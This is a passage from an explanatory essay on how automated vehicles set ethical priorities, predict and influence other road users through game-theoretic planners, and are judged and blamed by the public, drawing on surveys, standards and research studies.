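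Under the Ethical Valence Theory, Evans and colleagues would run the ethical calculation only in a dilemma, whereas Reed and colleagues propose running it all the time. Reed and colleagues point out that emergencies are inherently hard to specify in advance, so a function reserved for them would need a reliable definition of situations nobody has anticipated. A function that always runs would also cover ordinary situations, such as waiting behind a cyclist.

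### Priorities that officials have ruled out

Some public bodies have already limited which priorities a vehicle may use. The German commission quoted by Evans and colleagues bans distinctions by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The ban excludes their own example of a valence ranking, which depends on age. They suggest that designers could comply by ranking types of road user instead, for instance by vulnerability.

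Age is also difficult because it affects claims as well as valences. Old people are more likely to die in a given collision, so a vehicle might brake harder for an old pedestrian because the impact would do her more harm. This differs from favouring her out of respect for the elderly, which is the kind of distinction the commission bans, but the vehicle still has to estimate her age.

*Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO 39003, covers vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere. It lists matters for designers to consider without requiring any particular outcome. In an unavoidable collision, human life comes before property and minor injuries, and the vehicle shouldn't base its decision on personal attributes such as age or gender. If lives are at stake on both sides, the vehicle may decide based on a clear difference in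 numbers. Otherwise, the guidance suggests "first in, first out", a rule from queueing theory, under which the vehicle responds to whichever person it detected first.

ISO also rules out distinguishing by category of traffic, including whether someone is a vulnerable road user. Designers who tried to satisfy the German commission in the way Evans and colleagues suggest would therefore depart from ISO's guidance.

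A "first in, first out" rule, which gives priority to whoever the vehicle detects first, can favour people who are easy to see, even though it ignores people's worth. A tall man in a bright jacket may register before a child who steps out from behind a van, and the rule would then favour him whenever the two appeared together. A designer would need to know whom the sensors tend to detect late before calling the rule fair.

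The guidance isn't always consistent. Its policy on protecting other road users is to limit harm to them even if this means breaking traffic law. The maxim printed below that policy is to avoid surprising others, with the explanation that unlawful acts are unforeseeable and "should, therefore, not be allowed". On the narrow road, a vehicle that had to swerve over the line to avoid a falling cyclist would follow the policy but break the maxim.

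### What people said when asked

Reed later tried out the first stage of his proposal. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) asked the British public how a self-driving shuttle bus should behave. They recruited people mostly through Facebook and analysed 1,502 good-quality survey responses, in which people rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Fifteen people also attended one of two workshops in London.

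Five principles had broad enough support to count as "ethical red lines". Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, avoid taking risks to save time or money, and protect all road users equally. Companies should share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, provided they do so openly and respect privacy.

People were much less united when protecting one person meant endangering another. Respondents gave an average rating of 5.23 to the statement that the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, even at other people's expense, and a quarter chose the exact middle of the scale. They gave more support (6.96) to emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road, even at some risk of injury to passengers.

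Two statements resembled the cyclist example. People mostly agreed (7.68) that the bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, such as by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 mph. They agreed almost as strongly (7.32) that it should break the rules to avoid a collision, such as by swerving across the same lines to miss a pedestrian. A planner could satisfy both views by putting the rule about the lines above avoiding delay but below avoiding injury, which would keep the vehicle behind the cyclist. Under Suryana and colleagues' method, with equal weights, the vehicle overtook the cyclist, but their cyclist was riding only about a fifth as fast as the one in the statement.

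The red lines would be less useful to a programmer. "Don't take risks to save time" can't be taken literally, because a bus could fully obey it only by not driving at all. The workshop participants noticed this problem themselves. One described a driver who had edged out into a blocked junction and said, "if he hadn't edged out, I'd still be on the bus!" Another thought vehicles should never break the law, then imagined one waiting forever at a traffic light stuck on red.

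Reed and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate how much people care about eight factors, such as trust, legality and cost. They decided in advance which factors each statement counted for or against. For example, agreeing that the bus should avoid the pedestrian raised the score for other people's safety and lowered the score for passengers' safety, even if the person cared a great deal about both. Trust scored highest and cost lowest. Legality scored surprisingly low, apparently because several statements asked about breaking rules in an emergency. People in the workshops placed it near the top.

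The trial was a first attempt. It produced some limits that most people accept and a few rough priorities, but no formula. It isn't clear that a larger survey would find agreement on how to weigh passengers against other road users. Reed and colleagues recommend further work in which people watch simulated vehicles and judge what they do.

### Whether a vote can settle it

The case for a political answer rests on that lack of agreement. People who disagree about how much a cyclist's safety counts against the time of drivers in a queue will still share the road, and the vehicle will have to use some weighting. If elected legislators choose it, those who lose the argument have at least had a say and can try again at the next election. Legislators already make similar choices. A higher speed limit saves time but causes more deaths, and people who think a limit is too high usually accept that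 the authorities were entitled to set it.

A vote doesn't make a priority right. Suppose that 95 per cent of a town's voters drive and 5 per cent cycle. After a well-informed debate and a vote open to everyone, both conducted fairly, the town decides that risks to cyclists should count half as much as risks to drivers. The cyclists still have a good complaint about the decision itself.

A defender of voting could answer that a majority should not be able to override certain limits, just as an ordinary law cannot override constitutional rights. These limits could include the German ban on personal distinctions or a rule that everyone's risk counts equally. This would protect the cyclists, but somebody has to choose the limits, and people disagree about those too. ISO and the German commission both ban distinctions by age, while many visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young. Showing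 that the commission was right requires an argument about age and fairness, which a vote count cannot provide.

Another answer is that voting is meant to settle which priority a government may impose on people who disagree, not which priority is right. That seems correct, and it is enough for a regulator who has to approve a vehicle this year. But it means a vehicle with a democratically chosen weight for the cyclist's safety may be lawful, widely accepted and unjust to her. If the weight is public, she can look it up and campaign to change it. She has much less chance of doing so if it is a trade secret, or if a network learned it from other people's driving and nobody knows what it is.

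## How a vehicle predicts what other road users will do in response

The planner multiplies the weight given to the cyclist's safety, whoever sets it, by an estimate of the danger she will be in. That danger depends on what people do over the next few seconds, which depends partly on what the vehicle does. If the vehicle moves up close behind her, she may wobble or pull over.

### People as moving obstacles

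The simplest planner first predicts everyone else's path, then looks for a path that avoids them. It assumes that people won't change their movements in response to the vehicle. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that the industry commonly makes this assumption.

Ignoring how other drivers will respond to an automated vehicle does little harm on a quiet road. But suppose the vehicle has to join a motorway lane where the gaps between cars are too short for it. If it assumes that every driver will hold their speed, it will predict no gap long enough, so it will stop at the end of the slip road and wait. A human driver would indicate and edge over until somebody slowed down to let her in. Predictions that leave out the effect of her movement on other drivers will miss the gap that it creates.

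Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) say in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that staying out of everyone's way makes a car's behaviour "defensive and opaque". It can also be dangerous. On the narrow road, for example, a planner that expects the driver behind to keep following at the cyclist's pace does not account for the chance that he will lose patience and overtake.

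### Planning through the other driver's reaction

Sadigh and colleagues have the planner work out a reaction to each of its own candidate moves. They first need a reward function for the human driver, and they get it by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts from recorded driving and works backwards to the reward that would make such driving sensible. The planner then solves one problem inside another:

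driver's reaction to a move = the response with the highest reward for the driver, given that move

vehicle's choice = the move with the highest reward for the vehicle, given the driver's reaction to it

Here is a merge with invented rewards.

| Vehicle's move | Driver's response | Vehicle's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead of him | Brakes | 5 | −2 |
| Merge ahead of him | Keeps his speed | −100 | −50 |
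| Wait | Keeps his speed | 0 | 0 |

A planner that assumes the other driver will keep his speed assigns merging a reward of −100, so it waits. Sadigh and colleagues' planner predicts that he will brake if it merges, because braking would lose him 2 and keeping his speed would lose him 50. It therefore merges, for a reward of 5.

The merge is worthwhile only if the other driver brakes. If there is a chance q that he doesn't, the vehicle's expected reward is 5(1 − q) − 100q, which is positive only when q is below about 4.8 per cent. The researchers allow for mistakes by assuming that the probability of each response is proportional to e^(reward). With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. It makes a mistake less likely the worse its consequences for the driver, and with a difference of 48 between his rewards, the chance that he keeps his speed is less than one in a hundred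 billion billion. But a driver who is looking at his phone doesn't brake more reliably because the crash would be worse. The formula describes someone who weighs his options imperfectly, so the planner also needs to allow for a driver who hasn't noticed that he has a choice to make.

In Sadigh and colleagues' examples, the planner finds some recognisable manoeuvres that nobody programmed. The car merges in front of a driver to make him slow down, or blocks two lanes so that he moves to a third. At a junction it backs up slightly, and he goes first. Their user study suggests that the car can cause the reactions it plans for.

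### Finding out how someone drives

A planner that uses one reward function for everybody will misjudge both the timid and the aggressive. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, therefore let the car test the driver. It may inch forward at a junction to find out whether he will let it through. To produce such moves, the researchers reward the car for learning as well as for progress, as Sadigh and colleagues set out in a poster:

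reward = (uncertainty about the driver before the move − uncertainty after it) + λ × progress

λ sets how much progress is worth compared with information. In the 2018 experiments, active testing gave much better estimates than watching.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) shows why watching a driver may not reveal what he wants. Anyone stuck behind a slow vehicle drives slowly, so a vehicle that only watches will infer that he prefers that speed. The driver behind on the narrow road, for example, would seem to prefer 10 mph. In the paper's simulation, an automated vehicle probes to find the speed a driver would choose. If he wants to go faster than the researchers' cutoff of 23 metres per second (about 51 mph), the vehicle moves level with the widest gap in the next lane and brakes in front of him until he changes lanes.

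This may improve the flow of traffic, but most people would call it rude, and braking in front of a fast driver also puts him at risk for the sake of information or convenience. Inching forward is milder, but it suits only situations where the other party is free to refuse. The Waymo on Interstate 280 edged towards a gap beside patrol cars. Drivers accept this from each other in a merge, but police holding back traffic do not.

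### How much one driver cares about another

A driver with no interest in anyone else would never let a car in. Many drivers do let cars in, so a model of pure self-interest predicts them badly. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is a number for how much an agent weighs another's gains against its own, and they write it as an angle, φ:

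value of an action = (own reward × cos φ) + (the other's reward × sin φ)

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and counts only his own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, counts his own reward and the other person's equally. A purely altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other person's reward. A competitive driver, at −45°, counts the other person's gain as his own loss.

Suppose a driver can slow down to open a gap for a merging car. Slowing down gives him a utility of -1 and the other driver a utility of 4, while keeping the gap closed gives both 0.

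- At φ = 0°, opening the gap is worth (−1 × 1) + (4 × 0) = −1, so he keeps it closed.
- At φ = 45°, it is worth (−1 × 0.71) + (4 × 0.71) ≈ 2.1, so he opens it.

With these rewards, the driver's decision changes at tan φ = 1/4, or about 14°, so even a mildly considerate driver lets the other car in.

The software infers a driver's angle during a merge by predicting the path he would take at each of several angles and favouring the angle whose path best matches what he does. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only his own. In Schwarting and colleagues' version no one moves first, whereas *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes Sadigh's planners as playing a leader–follower game, in which the vehicle moves and the human responds.

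The predictions were tested on 92 merges recorded on a busy American highway. The baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Method | Squared error in predicted position (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game between egoists | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated moment by moment | 0.753 |

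Modelling the interaction as a game between egoists improves predictions only a little, and most of the improvement comes from the angle. The 25 per cent reduction is in squared error. The square root of that error, which is closer to what people mean by how far off a prediction is, falls by about 13 per cent.

The angle is also less of a personality trait than its origin in psychology suggests. In one recorded merge, the software rates the driver in the main lane as egoistic while he blocks the other car, more prosocial when he drops back a few seconds later, and egoistic again when he closes the gap after the car has merged. These changes, all within ten seconds, presumably don't reflect changes in his character. The software would infer the same angle whether he dropped back out of kindness or because he had only just seen the other car. Drivers who were merging were also rated as more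 competitive than drivers who weren't, which probably reflects the maneuver more than their personalities. The angle is a useful summary of what a driver is doing, but a planner shouldn't treat it as knowledge of what he values.

Timing is also a difficulty. In a simulated merge, the estimate was unreliable until the two cars began to get in each other's way, because selfish and kind drivers behave alike until then. The vehicle therefore learns whether a driver will let it in only after it has started to move over. Schwarting and colleagues tested their prediction method on real recordings, but they tested their vehicle's own merges and left turns only in simulation.

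Prediction has since moved towards large networks that learn interactions from recorded traffic without explicitly modelling them as a game. Waymo's MotionLM, from 2023, generates the paths of several road users together, step by step, so that each path can respond to the others. Such networks can learn habits that no one thought to put in a formula, but they are limited by the recordings, in which people mostly react to human drivers. A model trained on merging in Los Angeles may also predict merging in Rome poorly. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) found that research on different driving norms and on unspoken communication in different cultures was still limited.

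### Motion that others can read

Other road users also predict what the vehicle will do, and the vehicle can make this easier. In 2013, the roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early.

The most efficient way for a vehicle to move can differ from the way that makes its plan clearest to other road users. If the vehicle is going to wait behind a cyclist, the most efficient way is to coast up to her and match her speed at the last moment. Until then, an oncoming driver can't tell whether the vehicle is about to pull out. Slowing early and staying well inside the lane is less efficient, but it shows the driver the vehicle's plan while he still has time to act on it.

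*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts, 2025) reviews research showing that pedestrians first go by a vehicle's speed and distance, then look for eye contact or a wave to confirm what they think. When nobody is at the wheel, pedestrians can't make eye contact with a driver, so they have to rely more on the vehicle's movements and lights.

Legible motion isn't necessarily considerate. A vehicle that accelerates hard at a zebra crossing makes its intention extremely clear.

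### Counting the inconvenience caused to others

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds consideration to the cost function directly. It defines discourtesy as the increase in another driver's cost that the vehicle causes. In simplified form:

cost of a path = vehicle's own cost + λ × (other driver's cost with this path − his cost otherwise)

In the earlier merge, the vehicle gained 5 and the other driver lost 2. With λ at 1, the vehicle still merges because 5 − 2 is positive. With λ at 3, the total is 5 − 6, so it waits or looks for a place where it can merge without making the other driver brake. A courteous planner leaves the other driver more space. The researchers also found that a courtesy term helps explain recorded human driving, so people seem to do something similar.

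To apply the formula, we have to specify what "otherwise" means. The driver stuck behind the vehicle on the narrow road may lose three minutes and blame the vehicle for all of them. Without the vehicle, he would still have been behind the cyclist, though perhaps he could have passed after two minutes. On that comparison, the vehicle delayed him by one minute. Compared with a vehicle that had crossed the line and led the way, it delayed him by nearly three.

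Courtesy in this sense is narrower than a prosocial angle, because it gives the vehicle a reason not to make other road users worse off but no reason to help them. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) goes further by having the vehicle plan a merge to maximise the combined reward of both drivers, whereas Sadigh's planner maximises only the vehicle's own reward.

*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five strategies for courtesy and found that courteous vehicles could themselves benefit, particularly in heavy traffic. But in moderate and heavy traffic, egoistic vehicles produced better mobility and a fairer distribution than altruistic ones with the same level of courtesy, though they were less safe.

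### What they would have agreed to

Better prediction can't fully solve those two drivers' problem. Each is willing to go first or second, as long as the other does the opposite. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, and game theory doesn't determine which one will occur. If each driver tries to predict the other, he has to predict what the other predicts about him, and so on.

Nick Chater, Jennifer Misyak and colleagues, who study the psychology of reasoning, think people coordinate through what they call virtual bargaining. Each person works out what they would both have agreed to if they had been able to talk, and then does their part. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can both see that they would probably agree to let the one who is already nearly on it go first, so they don't need to discuss it.

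Suppose there is a lay-by 200 metres ahead on the narrow road, and eight drivers are waiting behind the cyclist. If she pulls in, she loses perhaps 15 seconds and gets rid of the queue, and the drivers save a couple of minutes each. If they could all talk, they would probably agree to this. The vehicle would hang back until the lay-by so that she could slow down without fear of being hit, and the other drivers would not overtake before then. If she rides past the lay-by, she has declined, and the vehicle should keep its distance and wait for the next opportunity.

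If the next lay-by is three miles away, she would have to get off and stand in the nettles, and she could reasonably refuse. The drivers might then ask the vehicle to cross the line when the road is clear. The bargain could include that only if people may agree among themselves to break a traffic law, and the oncoming driver would have to agree too.

This explains the difference between agreeing to yield and giving in to a threat, which prediction alone misses. A vehicle that drives up close behind the cyclist may also get her to pull in, just as the planner predicted, but it would do so by threatening her. Virtual bargaining can go wrong in the same way, because real bargains depend on what each side can do if the talks fail, and a two-tonne car can do much more to a cyclist than she can do to it. The method treats her fairly only if the imagined negotiation rules out threats, a moral condition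 that somebody has to add.

It also assumes that everyone can work out the same bargain. A six-year-old can't, and a tourist may think a flash of the headlights means "get out of my way", as it does at home, when the local meaning is "go ahead". Human drivers may also doubt that a machine will keep its side of an unspoken agreement, which is another reason for the vehicle to show clearly what it is about to do.

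### Danger as others see it

Other road users don't know an automated vehicle's plan. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this makes the risk of a manoeuvre different for each person involved. In their example, a vehicle overtakes a slower car, passes through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The vehicle calculates a low risk because it has measured the gap and has no uncertainty about its own path. But the other driver suddenly finds a car in front of him. If he brakes hard or swerves, the manoeuvre has endangered people even though the vehicle's measurements were right.

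Their planner calculates the expected severity of a collision twice. One figure uses the vehicle's uncertainty about the others. The other uses its estimate of how uncertain they are about the vehicle, and can also allow for a collision being worse for them. It then takes the average:

collective risk = (risk from the vehicle's position + risk from the others' positions) / 2

Researchers tested the collective planner in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merges and a highway. Compared with a planner that considered only its own vehicle, it increased the risk to its vehicle by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. At a T-junction, for example, the vehicle with the self-interested planner turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the one with the collective planner stopped to let a car pass. A purely altruistic planner did worst overall,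 because it put its vehicle in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

The planner isn't always more cautious. When other road users had a clear idea of what the vehicle would do, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two cars. When they were less sure, it slowed down and merged behind the second car. That seems right, and it means the vehicle itself benefits from making its intentions clear, since people who can foresee its path leave it more options.

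The size of the benefit is much less certain. The other cars in these simulations didn't react to the vehicle, so none of them could brake in alarm, which was the danger in the blind-spot example. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because models of how people predict an automated vehicle are still at an early stage. And they measured the same quantity the planner was built to reduce, so it ought to do well on that measure.

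The passenger in the vehicle takes on the extra risk. She might not mind if she is as willing to share risk as Krügel and Uhl's participants were, but she should probably know about it before she gets in.

On the narrow road, the collective calculation makes crossing the line less attractive because it includes the oncoming driver's uncertainty as well as the vehicle's own.

### What people expect of a slow vehicle in a crowd

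Pedestrians in a shopping centre have no lanes and hardly any rules, so a vehicle there depends more on custom. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2021), Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart with a top speed of 9.5 mph. They showed sketches of nine situations and asked half the participants to answer as pedestrians and half as passengers.

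People applied the rules of the road indoors, expecting the cart to overtake a group on the left, as a faster vehicle would on an American road. They also expected it to keep out of the middle of the crowd. They thought it safer for the cart to slow down or stop than to swerve round someone, and they felt safer if it signalled before taking priority. They wanted it to stop completely for a child running about.

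The most useful result for the cyclist concerns a cart stuck behind one pedestrian. People who answered as passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian, because they thought that was safest and that a cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. People who answered as the pedestrian mostly said they would move aside. They didn't like having the cart behind them, and some were afraid it would hit them.

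A planner that learned from these pedestrians would correctly predict that driving up behind people clears a path. If its cost function rewarded progress and ignored the pedestrians' anxiety, it would learn to do this as often as possible, while the passengers would believe that the cart was waiting politely.

These answers are based on sketches seen from above, which can't show how fast a cart is coming or how heavy it looks. Golchoubian and colleagues couldn't run tests with a real cart during the pandemic, and they call the norms tentative. People in countries that drive on the left would presumably want some of the norms reversed.

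### Who takes advantage of whom

The golf cart could get its way because people are afraid of it. The merging vehicle in the first table similarly gained 5 by leaving the driver to choose between losing 2 and losing 50. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, warns that agents who maximise their own rewards tend to exploit other people's vulnerability, which destroys the trust that cooperation depends on. Losing 2 once is a small annoyance, but a commuter who loses 2 to every automated vehicle he meets will start closing the gap when he sees one coming, and the planner will then be wrong to predict that he will brake.

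People can also exploit the vehicle. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport and cities, described in 2018 how a pedestrian and a driver play a version of chicken at every crossing. Each would like the other to give way, but a collision is far worse for the pedestrian. Suppose she gains 1 by stepping out if the car yields, loses 1,000 if it doesn't, and gets 0 if she waits. If the chance of its yielding is p, stepping out is worth it when:

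p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1,000 > 0

which means p > 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. Most human drivers would brake for her. But if one in 500 is drunk or reading a message, p is 99.8 per cent and she waits. If she trusts an automated vehicle to stop 9,999 times in 10,000, she goes, and so does everyone behind her. In a busy city centre the vehicle might hardly move.

Pedestrians could not tell 99.8 from 99.99 per cent by watching traffic, so their beliefs are what matter. Motamedi and colleagues cite research in which pedestrians expected automated vehicles to give way more readily, or even always to stop, and one of the studies linked this belief to riskier behaviour. How people behave on real streets is less clear. In 2020, Jayaraman and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how pedestrians behaved around automated and human-driven vehicles. In another study in the review, most people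 who met a car that seemed to have no driver stepped out in front of it without hesitating, but they took more care if it drove aggressively.

Some people have noticed that a driverless car won't run them over if they block its way. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo to stop it from leaving while they asked the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver might not have run them over either, but the men couldn't have been as sure of that. This single incident doesn't show how often pedestrians exploit these cars to cross the road.

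Fines or embarrassment could deter the pedestrian in the game without making the vehicle less reliable. If they subtract 2 from her payoff for stepping out, she loses overall even when the car is certain to stop. She would also wait if the car failed to yield once in 500 times, but it would then be killing some people to deter the rest, and no regulator could approve that. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* tested the effect of such penalties in virtual reality by having people deliver pizzas across busy streets, sometimes with bystanders or law enforcement present. Participants jaywalked more in front of automated vehicles, largely because the risk was lower, and formal rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of any vehicle.

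A company can also change how its vehicles drive while still having them stop for people. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had been making its cars more assertive, which the company considered necessary in San Francisco's busy traffic. An assertive car may creep forward at a crossing so that people have to decide whether to go, and still stop if anyone does. This changes pedestrians' beliefs more than their actual risk. It also frightens people who never meant to exploit the car's willingness to stop, including those who walk slowly.

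### When people learn the policy

A planner predicts a few seconds ahead, but people may take months to adjust to how a fleet of vehicles drives. In 2014, the engineer Noah Goodall gave the example of an automated vehicle that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the vehicle minimises expected injury, it hits the one with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. He is worse off for having taken care, and if riders learn of the policy, some may stop wearing helmets.

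The policy gives riders little reason to stop wearing helmets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rider dies in 10 per cent of crashes without a helmet and in 6 per cent with one, and that for every 10,000 crashes helmeted riders have, the policy adds one in which the vehicle chooses to hit a rider because of his helmet. Helmets would prevent 400 deaths in the 10,000 crashes, and the extra crash would add an expected 0.06 deaths. No rider who did this calculation would stop wearing a helmet, though some might after reading a headline about the policy. The unfairness to helmeted riders is harder to dismiss, because it remains even if nobody changes their behaviour.

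In ordinary driving the incentive could be much stronger. If a cost function assigns a lower expected harm to anyone in a helmet, the planner will leave a helmeted cyclist slightly less room every time it passes one, which happens thousands of times a day. Human drivers may already do this. The psychologist Ian Walker reported in 2007 that drivers passed him more closely when he wore a helmet, although a later reanalysis of his data disputed this. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving helmets out of the planner's calculation of passing distance.

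The same slow learning would happen on the narrow road. If automated vehicles always wait behind cyclists, regular drivers will learn to recognise them and overtake early, before a queue builds up. Some cyclists will feel safe enough to ride in the middle of the lane, and other people may take up cycling. These changes are too slow to appear in the few seconds that the planner considers on any one trip, so the developer or the regulator has to look for them across the whole fleet.

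## How people judge an automated vehicle, and whether it can predict their verdict

A driver who has learned to overtake automated vehicles before a queue builds up has probably also formed an opinion of them. He may act on it long after the encounter, by complaining to the council or voting for a ban, or when he sits on a jury. His opinion is harder to predict than his overtaking, because a camera can show whether a prediction of his car's path was right but not what he thought.

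### Four judgements about one stop

Suppose an automated vehicle is driving down a street lined with parked vans. Its sensors detect a toddler between two of the vans, heading for the road, and it brakes hard. Her father catches her at the kerb. The driver behind, who saw only an empty road and sudden brake lights, stops just short of the vehicle's bumper. He might make any of four judgements, which people often confuse with one another.

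He may think the vehicle was wrong to brake. That judgement depends on the norm that drivers shouldn't brake hard for no reason, and on what he believes happened. The norm is fine, but he is wrong about what happened. The father holds the same norm and thinks the vehicle did exactly the right thing.

He may also blame someone, which means judging that an agent did wrong and is answerable for it. Blame depends on what the agent caused, what it knew, why it acted and whether it could have done otherwise. If a human driver had braked because a wasp flew into her face, he would probably forgive her. It is less clear how to ask about software's motives, so people may instead judge the company that made the vehicle. The outcome matters too, so he would probably blame the vehicle more if he had hit it and hurt his neck, even though it would have driven in the same way.

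Another road user may find the vehicle discourteous even if it broke no rule, depending on whether he thinks it disregarded him. A human driver could have raised a hand in apology.

Finally, a road user may decide not to trust automated vehicles, which is a judgement about what they will do next time. People can distrust a vehicle even if no one has done wrong, just as they distrust an icy bridge. Distrust can also spread from a vehicle to its maker. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, in part because it said the company had misrepresented how safe its vehicles were.

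Observers base all four judgements on the movement and outcome they can see. A van hid the vehicle's reason for braking from the driver. If he later sees the father carrying the toddler away, he may reverse all four.

### Whether people hold machines to a different standard

Bertram Malle and colleagues published the first direct comparison of moral judgements about people and robots in 2015. They ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless it was switched to a side track, where it would kill one. For some, a repairman could switch the train, and for others, a repair robot could. Participants expected the robot to switch the train more strongly than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for switching the train than for leaving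 it alone.

Jamy Li, Malle and others asked the same question about cars in 2016 and got a different result. In one experiment, 120 American adults read about a crash between a pedestrian and a car. When the car or its driver was at fault, they assigned less responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver, and they assigned more to the manufacturer and the government if the car was self-driving. In a second experiment, another 120 adults thought a car should hit one pedestrian to save five, whether a person or a computer was driving.

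In a 2020 study of shared control, Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories the main driver makes a mistake and the backup fails to correct it. In others the main driver drives correctly and the backup wrongly intervenes. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Niek Beckers and colleagues found in 2022 that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

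These results suggest that a human in the car takes blame that would otherwise fall on its maker. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. But a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its maker can't count on the same leniency.

In two studies in 2021, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared how people judge mistakes by automated vehicles and human drivers in easy and difficult situations. Participants were more lenient toward both when the situation was difficult. They still blamed the automated vehicle more, even in situations that might be harder for a machine than for a person.

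Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that people may blame an automated vehicle even for a crash that someone else caused. In three experiments, participants read about crashes in which one of the vehicles was not at fault. When that vehicle was automated, they paid more attention to it and were more inclined to imagine how it could have avoided the crash or reduced the damage. They then held its maker more liable than they held a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position.

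The results of Li and Franklin appear to conflict, perhaps partly because the studies differed in who else participants could blame. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that people give a human driver 70 for a crash and the maker of her car 5, but give an automated vehicle 50 for the same crash and its maker 40. The automated vehicle gets less blame than the driver, but the vehicle and its maker together get 90, while the driver and her car's maker get 75. If one study measured blame only for the driver or vehicle and another included the makers, they could report opposite results even if their participants had the same opinions. The wording of the questions may also matter, because "responsible" can mean only that something caused the crash.

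Malle and Li disagree about whether people are more likely to want a machine than a human to sacrifice one person to save many. This may be because a mine robot differs from a car, or because a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 120 people. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that people judge machines differently from humans in some situations, but can't predict their verdicts just by adding a fixed penalty for being a machine.

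In all these experiments, participants also knew the facts, including who had made the mistake, whereas the driver behind the braking vehicle has to guess.

### Measuring who took away whose options

Computing a verdict requires a measure of how responsible one road user is for another's trouble. Engineers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that define the proper response to each traffic situation. Under these rules, whoever departed from the proper response is responsible for a collision. The rules are clear, but they count a departure against a driver even when it helped someone.

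George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, use a graded measure instead. They look at all the ways a road user could speed up, slow down or steer over the next few seconds, and call the ones that avoid a collision feasible. One agent is causally responsible for another's path to the extent that its move shrinks the other's feasible actions, compared with the move that people would normally expect of it:

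responsibility = (options left by the expected move − options left by the actual move) / options left by the expected move

In the main example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves her 30 per cent fewer feasible actions than if it had kept its course, so its score is 0.3. She slows down, which gives the robot 10 per cent more feasible actions, so her score is −0.1. Positive scores are called assertive and negative scores courteous.

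Now take the vehicle that brakes for the toddler. Suppose the driver behind has 100 possible manoeuvres. If the vehicle keeps its speed, 80 of them avoid a collision. If it brakes gently, 60 do, and if it brakes hard, 40 do. The vehicle brakes hard, and its score depends on what it should have done:

| Expected move | Options it leaves the driver behind | Vehicle's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed | 80 | (80 − 40) / 80 = 0.50 |
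| Brake gently | 60 | (60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33 |
| Brake hard | 40 | (40 − 40) / 40 = 0 |

The driver behind sees an empty road, so he expects the vehicle to keep its speed and holds it half responsible for his fright. The father expects it to brake hard, so he gives it a responsibility score of zero. The formula is useful because it traces their disagreement to a single input, the move each of them expects. But it can't determine which expectation is right, and George and colleagues call designing acceptable expected moves an open challenge.

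The measure can also conflict with people's intuitions. In one example, two agents are on crossing paths. If one slows down, it scores 0.1 because it stays in the other's way for longer, and if it accelerates, it scores −0.2 because it clears the crossing sooner. George and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to blame whoever speeds up, but the measure rates speeding up as courteous. A vehicle that used the score to predict people's opinions would therefore predict approval for accelerating through a junction.

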